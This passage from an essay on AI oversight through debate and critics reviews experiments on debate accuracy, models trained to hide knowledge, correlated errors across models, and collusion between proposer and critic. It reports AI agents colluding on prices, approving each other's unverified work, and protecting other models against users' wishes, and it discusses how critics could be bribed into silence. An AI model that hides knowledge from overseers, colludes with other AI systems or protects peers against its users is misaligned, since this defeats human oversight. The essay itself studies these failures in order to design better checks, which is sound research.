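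A dishonest debater in these experiments resembles a proposer who knowingly leaves out a side effect. The opponent knows which passages the dishonest debater leaves out, can freely show them to the judge and wants to do so. These are nearly the conditions under which Milgrom and Roberts expect full disclosure, so the 84% accuracy probably overstates how well debate would work when the critic knows less. Even so, the honest debater failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong.

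Like the experiment with handwritten digits, these debates provide little evidence about unforeseen omissions, because both debaters had seen every fact the judge needed. They also knew from the question what to look for.

#### From human debaters to AI

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the expert and found no real difference between debate and consultancy, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant than when it argued for the right one.

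In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues made AI debaters more persuasive, partly by best-of-N selection. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The study also tested versions in which a human judge took part in the exchange. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found a similar benefit from training the debaters. Arcadia's programming results also fit this pattern, because pressure to persuade did harm when the proposer argued alone and helped when it had an opponent.

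Later comparisons differ on how much debate helps the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate beat consultancy with all five types of judge, human and AI, by up to 19 percentage points. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found no difference in accuracy when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. Its confidence fell in every condition, even those in which its accuracy rose, so a drop in confidence did not indicate that it had been misled.

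Debaters may also adapt to the judge. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, models that could choose a side tended to pick the one the judge seemed to favor, even when it conflicted with their own earlier views. The debater who spoke second also had an advantage. A critic told to argue against a plan can't choose its side, but it still chooses its objections. If it also tends to follow the judge's views, it might concentrate on side effects the judge already worries about and neglect those the judge has never considered.

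### Questioning a model that keeps a secret

In the hidden-text experiments, debaters had opponents who knew the facts, but an investigator questioning an AI proposer may have no help from anyone who does. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but, when asked, said it did not know the user's gender. An AI auditor then tried to discover the hidden knowledge.

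Direct questions brought denials, so the researchers tried indirect methods, including some that examine the model's internal states. The most effective was to write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue. For a reservoir plan, an investigator might start the proposer's reply with "The test result I left out was". The continuation would only be a lead, because a model that had left nothing out would also have to finish the sentence.

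Questioning does not always work. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), models with hidden objectives kept them secret under interrogation, even when the researchers wrote part of the model's side of the conversation. After the researchers trained the models to admit their factual mistakes when asked, questioning drew out at least 28% of the details of the hidden objective on every task, and all of them on one task.

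Multiple-choice questions that offered full statements worked better than open-ended questions, and often better than yes-or-no questions. Starting with a multiple-choice question helped because a model that had answered honestly tended to stand by its answer and add details later. When the researchers dropped the opening multiple-choice question and asked more open-ended questions, the models denied or refused more often.

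The training changed only how the models answered under interrogation. A proposer trained this way might therefore still leave the toxin out of its plan and disclose it only if asked.

In *RPS* (2026), an AI lawyer uses questioning strategies on a client who is hiding unfavorable facts. One strategy is to ask about specific times, places, people and transactions, since these questions are hard to evade. Another is to compare the client's account with other evidence and ask about the inconsistencies. In an adaptive version, a language model reads the whole conversation and then rewrites the plan for the next round of questions.

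In the reservoir example, the equivalent questions would be "Who tested the water in March?" and "Why does the invoice list a toxin test that the plan doesn't mention?" Asking either one takes some prior knowledge, and so does writing the options for a multiple-choice question.

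## When proposer and critic share blind spots

In several of the experiments so far, one AI model played both proposer and critic. This arrangement works well when the proposer has information about a side effect and withholds it. Suppose the proposer has read a laboratory report about the toxin but leaves the toxin out of the reservoir plan. A critic that is a copy of the same model, working from the same files, has the same information and needs only a reason to mention it. But if the plan omits the toxin because the model learned in training that the species is harmless, the critic learned the same thing and will find nothing missing.

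A shared blind spot is a consequence that proposer and critic both fail to see for a common reason. That reason may be similar training, a wrong figure in a document they both rely on, or a danger nobody has discovered yet. A critic from another developer can help only with the effects of similar training, and the evidence so far suggests that it helps less than one might hope.

### How much a second critic adds

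Suppose two critics each miss 20% of omissions. If their misses are independent, the second critic misses a fifth of what the first one missed, so only 4% of omissions get past both. In practice, misses tend to coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply a standard formula to AI models that check each other. If the critics miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

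share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

If two critics each miss 20% of side effects and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of side effects, three times the 4% that two independent critics would both miss. The same formula applies to a proposer that fails to foresee a side effect and a critic that fails to notice it.

More critics may not help if they share blind spots. Suppose the same 10% of omissions are invisible to every model in a family that one developer built from similar data. Each critic from that family misses all of these and one in nine of the rest, or 20% in total. If their misses among the rest are independent, two critics together miss 11.1% and three miss 10.1%, but adding more can't reduce the share below 10%.

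With three or more critics, the correlations between pairs don't determine this floor, as *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves. For example, if three critics each miss 20% of omissions and every pair jointly misses 12%, the share that all three miss could be anything from 4% to 12%. To find the actual share, a judge would have to run all three on past plans with known side effects and count the side effects that none of them caught.

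### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI critics existed. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The method relies on the programs failing on different inputs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

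Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures had been independent. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and students from both universities made the shared faults.

One fault the students shared was forgetting that three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 180 degrees, not only if it is 0. The students had strict instructions not to discuss the project, so they probably made the same mistake because this case is easy to forget.

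A second program would still have been very useful. The paper's counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 tests in a million, while two programs picked at random failed together on about 13. Independent failures would have reduced that to about 0.4, so an engineer who assumed independence would have been far too optimistic.

Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues further that no experiment can establish independence when failures must be extremely rare. The question is topical again because AI has made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.

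### Whether language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models, mainly through their answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33% for random choices, and 42% of the time on another, compared with 13%.

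Models from the same developer agreed more often, but models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, because two accurate models will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. Their measure is

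similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. By chance they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 1% of the time. If they in fact agree 80% of the time, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. The full measure also takes into account how much probability each model gives to each option.

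Both studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions did not seem to explain much of the rise.

Better models can jointly miss fewer omissions even when their errors are more correlated. If two critics each miss 20% of omissions with a correlation of 0.3, they jointly miss 8.8%. If two better critics each miss 10% with a correlation of 0.6, they jointly miss 6.4%. But the second critic now catches 36% of the first one's misses instead of 56%, so adding it helps a judge less.

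Goel and colleagues asked nine models to grade, without an answer key, free-form answers from 39 other models. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. An AI judge may therefore be too generous to a proposer that shares its misconceptions.

#### Questions that every model gets wrong

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reported that all 37 models it tested missed the same 160 of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Finding an omission, however, is an open-ended task, and models seem to fail together more often on such tasks. Chen tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all 67 failed the same 5.2% of math problems, 7.9% of programming problems and 12.7% of science questions that they had to answer in their own words.

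The math figure comes from only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%. Even so, the figure is more than twice what a statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicts. Some problems seem to make all the models fail for a common reason.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the overlap as a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel is worth

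*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ] votes.

Nine models from seven developers had an average correlation of 0.39 when they judged whether one sentence followed from another, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. By the same measure, human panels were worth about four to six independent votes.

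Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. Some sentences were ambiguous, so the models may sometimes have shared a reasonable reading rather than a mistake. But differences in how much people disagreed about each item explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

### Critics from different developers

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the proposer, critic and judge all came from the same model family. A commenter suggested that a judge might follow a related critic's arguments more easily, but also overlook the same errors. The researchers thought the shared errors would matter more, and planned to test pairings of models from different families.

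*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) directly compares critics from different developers, although without a judge. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts and planted 150 errors in them. GPT-5.4, two Gemini 2.5 models and new sessions of Claude then reviewed the documents.

One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 57% of the errors, compared with 43% for two Claude reviews. But two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52%, and the mixed pair's lead over them could be due to chance. Much of the gain may therefore have come because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, rather than because it differs from Claude. Results also varied widely between three rounds of Claude reviews, which found 56, 37 and 29 errors. A program matched the objections to the errors, and nobody checked the matches.

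In this experiment, all four models were bad at noticing omissions, and the choice of developer made little difference. In a typical review, they found 35% to 58% of factual errors but only 14% to 21% of the places where a document lacked something it needed.

Starting a new session with the same model changed even less. Claude reviewed each document it had written, both in the same conversation and in new sessions without the original request. These two kinds of review shared about 60% of their findings, at least as much as two new sessions shared with each other (52%). Claude shared only 37% to 46% of its findings with models from other developers. Withholding the original request from those models had small and inconsistent effects on the quality of their reviews.

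Letting copies talk to each other doesn't seem to help either. In an experiment in *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), ten copies of a small model discussed hard questions and then voted. They did no better than copies that corrected their own answers alone, and used two to three times as much text. Copies often adopted the majority's answer uncritically, even when they saw only two others. The models were small and had no assigned roles, but it still seems wise to collect each critic's objections before it sees anyone else's.

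#### AI reviewers and human reviewers

A human critic may differ from an AI critic more than two AI critics differ from each other. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 scientific papers. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and three AI models from different developers. Among pairs of criticisms of the same paper, 21% made the same point when they came from two different AI reviewers, compared with 3% when they came from two different human reviewers.

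The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the AI reviewers could raise at most five points and the human reviewers had no limit. Short lists of major problems overlap more easily than long lists that include minor ones. But the scientists also complained that the three AI reviews were repetitive.

Together, the three AI reviewers raised 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms. For 83% of the human criticisms, they commented on the same part of the paper, whether or not they made the same point. Similarly, an AI panel might question the copper dose, but for a different reason than a water engineer would.

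Human reviewers didn't raise about a quarter of the AI reviewers' points, and 82% of those points were correct. Some came from reading the authors' code, which one scientist admitted to rarely doing because it takes so long. The AI reviewers more often misjudged a field's norms, and sometimes said that something was missing when it was in the paper. For a reservoir plan, an AI critic could search every log while an engineer who knows the dam checks whether the plan makes sense there.

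### When the different critic is weaker

A critic from another family may be less capable or know less about the proposal. The table shows invented cases in which the first critic misses 20% of omissions.

| Second critic | Misses alone | Correlation with the first | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.50 | 12% |
| Different family, equally good | 20% | 0.25 | 8% |
| Different family, weaker | 35% | 0.25 | 12% |
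| Different family, much weaker | 50% | 0.25 | 15% |

Halving the correlation helps considerably if the critics are equally good, but using a critic that misses 35% of omissions cancels the gain. In practice, choosing a critic from a different model family may reduce the correlation by less than half. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 models. They used simple classifiers to judge, from each model's internal activity, whether the model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

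Correlation accounted for only about half of these shared errors. The rest would have occurred even if the models had erred independently, because each was often wrong. The rate of shared error ranged from 0.5% to 29% across model pairs and datasets, so a developer would do better to measure it for particular pairs than to choose a critic based on who made it.

In Song's experiment, the smallest outside model found 20% of the planted errors per review, fewer than the 27% that Claude found in its own work. Gaps in the outside critics' knowledge also led them to raise some false alarms, such as claiming that a real software feature did not exist.

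But a weaker critic from another model family can be more useful than its detection rate suggests. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own work detected the most errors, but its final answers did not improve. A cheaper model from another family produced the largest improvement. When the proposer rejected its own answer, it left the answer unchanged 41% of the time, compared with 14% when the cheaper model rejected it. The cheaper model detected fewer errors, but a larger share of its rejections were correct.

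Models may also be unusually bad at judging their own reasoning. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about sound recordings, found that most critics, including some of the strongest, did worse at judging their own reasoning than other models' reasoning.

An outside critic has a further disadvantage when the proposer knowingly leaves out a side effect, because the critic doesn't know what the proposer knows. A developer could give the outside critic the proposer's records, or use two critics. A copy of the proposer would compare the plan with the records, and an outside model or a person would look for dangers the proposer never considered.

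### Blind spots that remain

Using different models doesn't help when they all rely on the same wrong fact. At Palm Island, the estimate of the water volume was probably far too high. If two critics from different developers had both used that estimate, they would have approved the same excessive dose. Measuring the depth of the water would have helped more than adding a third critic. In the experiments with people, questioners also did better when they had related information of their own. Song's reviewers sometimes had less information than usual but never had an additional source, so that experiment doesn't show how much an additional source would help an AI critic.

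A judge can detect some shared errors without knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors this way, depending on the dataset.

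The check fails if both models are consistently wrong. Models that believe the algae are harmless will affirm that the treated water contains no algal toxin and deny that it contains any. The judge can't distinguish this from two models agreeing on the truth.

Experiments also tend to understate shared blind spots, because researchers can count only the errors they know about. Knight and Leveson conceded that all 27 programs and the reference program might contain the same fault, though they thought it very unlikely. Tests that deliberately leave side effects out of a plan have the same limit, because researchers can leave out only the side effects they have thought of.

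Before 1979, no critic from any developer could have warned that *Cylindrospermopsis* was toxic, even if trained on everything in print, because no publication had reported it. But a critic might have noticed that the plan cited no test of the strain in the dam, and asked the managers to treat a tank of reservoir water first and test it on mice. That test would have been cheap, though a critic can't demand one for every conceivable danger.

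## When proposer and critic both gain from silence

A critic that has noticed a side effect may still earn more reward by not mentioning it. If the proposer also gains from that silence, the two are colluding, even if they never agreed to. A zero-sum reward should rule this out, because the critic loses whatever the proposer gains from its silence. Some AI safety researchers therefore consider a zero-sum reward essential to debate, and warn that sensible-looking changes to the scoring could break it.

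### Scoring rules that reward silence

Suppose a critic has noticed a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the reservoir plan. If it says nothing, it has a 50% chance of winning the debate. If it mentions the flaw, there is a 10% chance that the judge gets too confused to reach a verdict. If the judge does reach a verdict, the critic's chance of winning rises to 55%. A win is worth one point and a loss nothing.

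| Critic's choice | Critic wins | Judge is confused | Proposer wins | Critic's average score if confusion is a draw | Critic's average score if confusion is a loss for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mention the flaw | 49.5% | 10% | 40.5% | 0.545 | 0.495 |

The critic mentions the flaw if confusing the judge counts as a draw, worth half a point to each side, but does slightly better to keep quiet if both sides lose. A critic that is already winning has more to lose. If it has an 80% chance of victory, speaking would lower its average score to 0.765. Penalizing both sides for a muddled debate gives them a common interest in avoiding difficult subjects, even though it seems to encourage clarity.

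The mixed reward that Elasky and colleagues hope to use is not zero-sum either, because both sides lose if they agree on a wrong answer. Its advantage is that a critic has no reason to invent an objection when it finds nothing wrong. Kenton and colleagues' critic, by contrast, ended up objecting to almost everything.

The weakness appears when a side effect is hard to explain. Suppose every gain or loss is one point, and a critic that knows about the toxin has only a 30% chance of convincing the judge. Objecting is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average. Approving the plan loses it a point only if the trainer later discovers that the plan was bad, so the critic will object only if the chance of discovery is above 40%. That chance may well be lower for a reservoir plan, and then the critic would approve it. If the game were zero-sum and the proposer won whenever the critic approved, the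 critic would object however small its chance of convincing the judge.

Even a zero-sum critic may stay silent at first, since debaters sometimes save their best objection for the last speech, when nobody can answer it. In a discussion of *suggestions for improving debate protocols in ai safety* (2026), contributors propose that the judge ignore any argument a debater could have made earlier, or that either side be allowed to give up a little reward for another round. One contributor also finds AI debaters too eager to agree with each other.

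### Opponents who want the same thing

A zero-sum reward makes two systems opponents only if winning is all they want. Skeptics point out that rewarding winning in training may produce systems that want something else, which merely accompanied winning during training. Two systems that want different things of this kind may both prefer interfering with the contest to arguing in it. Defenders of the zero-sum argument reply that a single AI system could interfere in the same way, so developers have to solve that problem with or without debate. This is a fair reply, but by making it the defenders concede that the reward alone doesn't make two systems opponents.

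Even systems with exactly opposite goals can favor the same plan if they hold different beliefs. Suppose the judge has the critic give the proposer a point if the copper treatment goes well, and the proposer give the critic a point if people fall ill. If the judge cancels the treatment, no points change hands. The proposer thinks the treatment has a 95% chance of going well, so it expects to gain 0.9 points. The critic knows about the toxin and puts that chance at 30%, so it expects to gain 0.4. Both want the treatment to go ahead, so the critic will not mention the toxin.

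The defenders propose using copies of one model, which mostly share their beliefs. But copies also share blind spots, so a developer who turns to a different model to find unforeseen side effects brings this problem back. It seems better to reward the critic according to the judge's verdict, before anyone carries out the plan, because the critic then gains by getting the plan rejected.

Opponents who deal with each other repeatedly have another reason to withhold criticism. At large computer science conferences, researchers say which papers they would like to review. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) models strangers who meet on social media, ask to review each other's papers and trade inflated scores. In the model, no such partnership survives once the rate of detection rises above a certain level.

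Suppose two AI systems take turns reviewing each other's plans, and reporting an omission earns the reviewer one point and takes three from the proposer. A reviewer who stays silent gives up one point now but may save three next time, if the other system stays silent in return. Silence is therefore worthwhile if the chance of another round is above one in three. If that chance is 90%, the judge would have to catch the pair and separate them about 63% of the time to make silence unattractive. With a zero-sum reward, the reviewer would give up exactly as much as the proposer gained, so staying silent would mean losing one point now for only a chance of saving one point later.

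In a zero-sum contest with more than two parties, two of them can both gain at the others' expense. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) finds that when review scores decide who gets access, reviewers become competitors, and collusion and sabotage reinforce each other. If a judge has many proposers criticize each other's plans, allies may stay silent about each other's plans and may raise false alarms about everyone else's.

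### Paying more than silence is worth

Economists have studied bribed silence since the 1980s. In the 1985 working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole considers an owner, a worker and a supervisor. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the worker's job is easy, and can hide this proof but not fake it. The worker earns more if the owner believes the job is hard, and so has a reason to pay the supervisor to stay silent. To prevent this, the owner must pay the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the worker would gain from keeping it hidden. Tirole concludes that such coalitions can considerably reduce supervision and communication within an organization.

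Suppose a contractor will earn $100,000 if the judge approves the copper plan, and a critic has proof of the toxin. The table gives payoffs in thousands of dollars.

| What the critic does | Critic | Contractor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the toxin for a bonus of 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Hides it for a bribe of 60 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Reports it for a bonus of 120 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

If the bonus is 40, both do better with the bribe. If it is 120, the contractor cannot match it, since silence is worth only 100 to the contractor.

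The judge can't solve the problem by making the contractor pay the critic's bonus. A contractor who would owe the critic 120 for reporting a toxin would pay up to 220 for the critic's silence. The bonus is zero-sum between them, but approval is worth another 100 to the contractor outside the contest, and the two can share that 100. AI systems may have no money to offer, but they can trade favors, as in the example of the two reviewers.

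The contractor can also pay the critic not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model. Suppose a search costs the critic 2 and has a 5% chance of finding the toxin. With a bonus of 120, the critic expects to make 6 − 2 = 4 by searching. The search would cost the contractor 5 on average, so both gain if the contractor pays the critic 4.5 to skip it. Preventing this deal takes a bonus above 140, although a bonus above 100 is enough to stop the critic from selling its silence once it has proof. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the person in charge can ignore deals to skip the search when searching is cheap and likely to produce information. Otherwise, the judge could pay for the search separately and ask to see the records.

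A very large bonus creates a different kind of collusion. A contractor with a sound plan earns 100. If the contractor instead deliberately omits a side effect for the critic to find, the two can share 120. One solution is to make concealment less valuable. If a hidden toxin has a 30% chance of being discovered later and costing the contractor the full 100, silence is worth only 70. A bonus of 80 would then be enough to get the toxin reported but too small to make staged omissions worthwhile.

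Bonuses also tempt critics to threaten honest proposers with false reports. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006) find that the best design for an organization may allow some bribery but never extortion. Extortion is worse because it penalizes a proposer who has behaved well, whereas a bribe is at least paid by one who has misbehaved. They recommend making information hard to fake. For the reservoir, this means paying critics only for omissions that an independent laboratory has confirmed, and adding enough to cover what they lose by disclosing.

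Whistleblower rewards rest on a similar idea, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) draws on research about them. But a bonus influences an AI critic only if the critic cares about it, or if training used it to shape the critic's behavior.

### Would very capable systems collude anyway?

Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that setting AI systems against each other stops working once they can reason about each other's code. Twenty superintelligent systems with different goals would then cooperate with each other but not with people.

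In Yudkowsky's example, one system designs tiny machines and has a hidden goal of filling the universe with staples. Another checks the designs and has a hidden goal of filling it with paperclips. The designer could commit itself to sharing the universe equally with any checker that approved its design. A checker that could verify this commitment would have a reason to approve, even if the two never exchanged a message about it. People can't verify such commitments, so they would have no part in the deal.

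Two systems that each want the whole universe can still gain by colluding. Suppose each values its own control of the future at 1, and control by its rival or by humanity at 0. If they collude and toss a coin for control, each expects 0.5, compared with 0 if humanity stays in charge. Colluding would be worth nothing only if each valued its rival's victory at −1. Yudkowsky accepts that systems with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but doubts that current training methods could produce them.

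Eric Drexler thinks collusion is much more fragile. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the case, which Drexler first made in a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely and meet repeatedly. A developer can instead use many different systems, give them opposing tasks, limit what they can tell each other, and have each work on a single question with no memory of earlier ones. If one honest report is enough to expose a plan, the proposer needs every critic to stay silent.

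Suppose each of ten critics has a 20% chance of reporting a side effect. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If they are copies that always make the same choice, it is 80%. Drexler's argument therefore depends on diversity among the critics, and the evidence on shared errors suggests that using models from different developers provides less of it than one might expect. The judge must also be able to tell a lone honest report from a false alarm.

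Yudkowsky's argument also requires AI systems to verify each other's commitments. That would take far more than reading a program, because today's models consist of billions of numbers that their own developers can't reliably interpret. Yudkowsky grants that developers might keep weaker systems from cooperating, but doubts that such systems could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler thinks systems with focused abilities could do a great deal of useful design and planning. Much of the dispute is therefore about how capable AI has to be before it is useful enough.

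Drexler claims only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, so an example of collusion doesn't refute the claim. But we also can't infer from it that any particular arrangement would work. A zero-sum reward helps, but a debate between two copies of one model is still a poor choice by Drexler's criteria, because it has few participants and they are as similar as possible. It would be unwise to rely on such a debate for systems at the level Yudkowsky has in mind.

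### What AI agents do now

Current AI agents sometimes cooperate against the interests of the people they serve, even without verified commitments. The clearest evidence comes from simulated markets. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 agents set prices over many periods. Each agent saw its own price, sales and profit, and most also saw their rivals' past prices. A seller that undercuts its rivals ends an advantage they all shared, much as a critic does when it reports an omission.

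| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| One patient agent, one simpler learning program | 2% or 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these results support Drexler. Collusion weakened when the agents differed in patience or information, and it had almost disappeared with five sellers. But adding a third seller raised prices, and a difference in size between the models hardly mattered, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Using a smaller critic from the same model family may therefore not prevent collusion. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that instructions optimized for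 profit made collusion more stable, and that it carried over to similar markets.

#### Agents that approve each other's work

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, used a task closer to a critic's. Two agents each inspected a piece of software, then decided whether to accept the other's work. The rules allowed them to accept it only after reading the other agent's complete record, but the record was too long to send, so they had to reject it. Accepting usually earned more, because the reward depended on whether the work had actually been done correctly. Shi and colleagues, who designed the task, had found collusion, in which both agents accepted anyway, in 94% of runs across ten models.

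Cahyono took pairs of agents that had begun to collude and changed one thing at a time. The table shows how often both still accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
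| Both agents' memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Correcting the reward was therefore not enough once the habit had formed, and replacing one agent didn't reliably help either. With rewards stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but its partner still accepted it in 56% to 99% of verdicts, depending on the model. With rewards continuing, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs, even though the newcomer was a different model. Bringing in a critic from elsewhere may therefore not break up a colluding pair. A new critic should at least start with a proposer that has no memory of the old one.

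More reassuringly, when Cahyono let the agents send complete records and planted faults in one agent's work, colluding agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, and agents with wiped memories never did. The colluders had become used to approving work they couldn't check, but they rarely covered up faults they could see. They were more like Bac and Kucuksenel's supervisor, who stops looking, than Tirole's, who hides the proof.

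Models sometimes protect each other even when nobody rewards them for it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model it tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, went against its users' wishes in order to protect another model.

None of this shows how often a trained critic would stay silent about a proposer's omission. The pricing agents could gain together, as could the agents in each of Cahyono's pairs, which a zero-sum reward would prevent. But good incentives don't guarantee an informative critic, as Guan and Hou found when their small models settled into uninformative play.

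### Planting omissions to test the critic

A judge can directly measure how often a critic reports omissions by planting some. The judge takes plans whose side effects are known, removes some of them from the descriptions and mixes the altered plans with real ones. If the critic reports 60 of 100 planted omissions, its catch rate for omissions of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%.

Planted omissions can also help distinguish a critic that doesn't see a problem from one that has a reason to keep quiet. The judge could give the critic some of the plans in a setting where silence benefits nobody, and comparable plans in its usual work with the proposer. If the critic reports 80% of the omissions in the first setting and 50% in the second, it can evidently recognize most of them, so the 30-point gap suggests a problem with its incentives or habits. If it reports 50% in both, it more likely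 has a blind spot. Cahyono's comparison between colluding agents and agents with wiped memories worked similarly.

Testing a critic with planted omissions also gives it a reason to keep looking. If only one real plan in 100 has a serious omission, a bonus for finding it may not justify the effort of reading all 100. Adding ten plans with planted omissions makes a reward about ten times as likely per plan, and the judge can confirm those finds without extra work. The tests would also expose a critic that had promised the proposer to approve everything, because it would miss all ten planted omissions. An honest critic that catches 60% of omissions would miss all ten only about once in 10,000 tries, if its misses were independent.

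Planting omissions fails if the critic can tell them from real ones, because it could then report only the planted ones. Invented hazards may be easy to recognize, so it is safer to take a real plan that discloses a side effect, delete the disclosure, and remove any other passage that would reveal the deletion.
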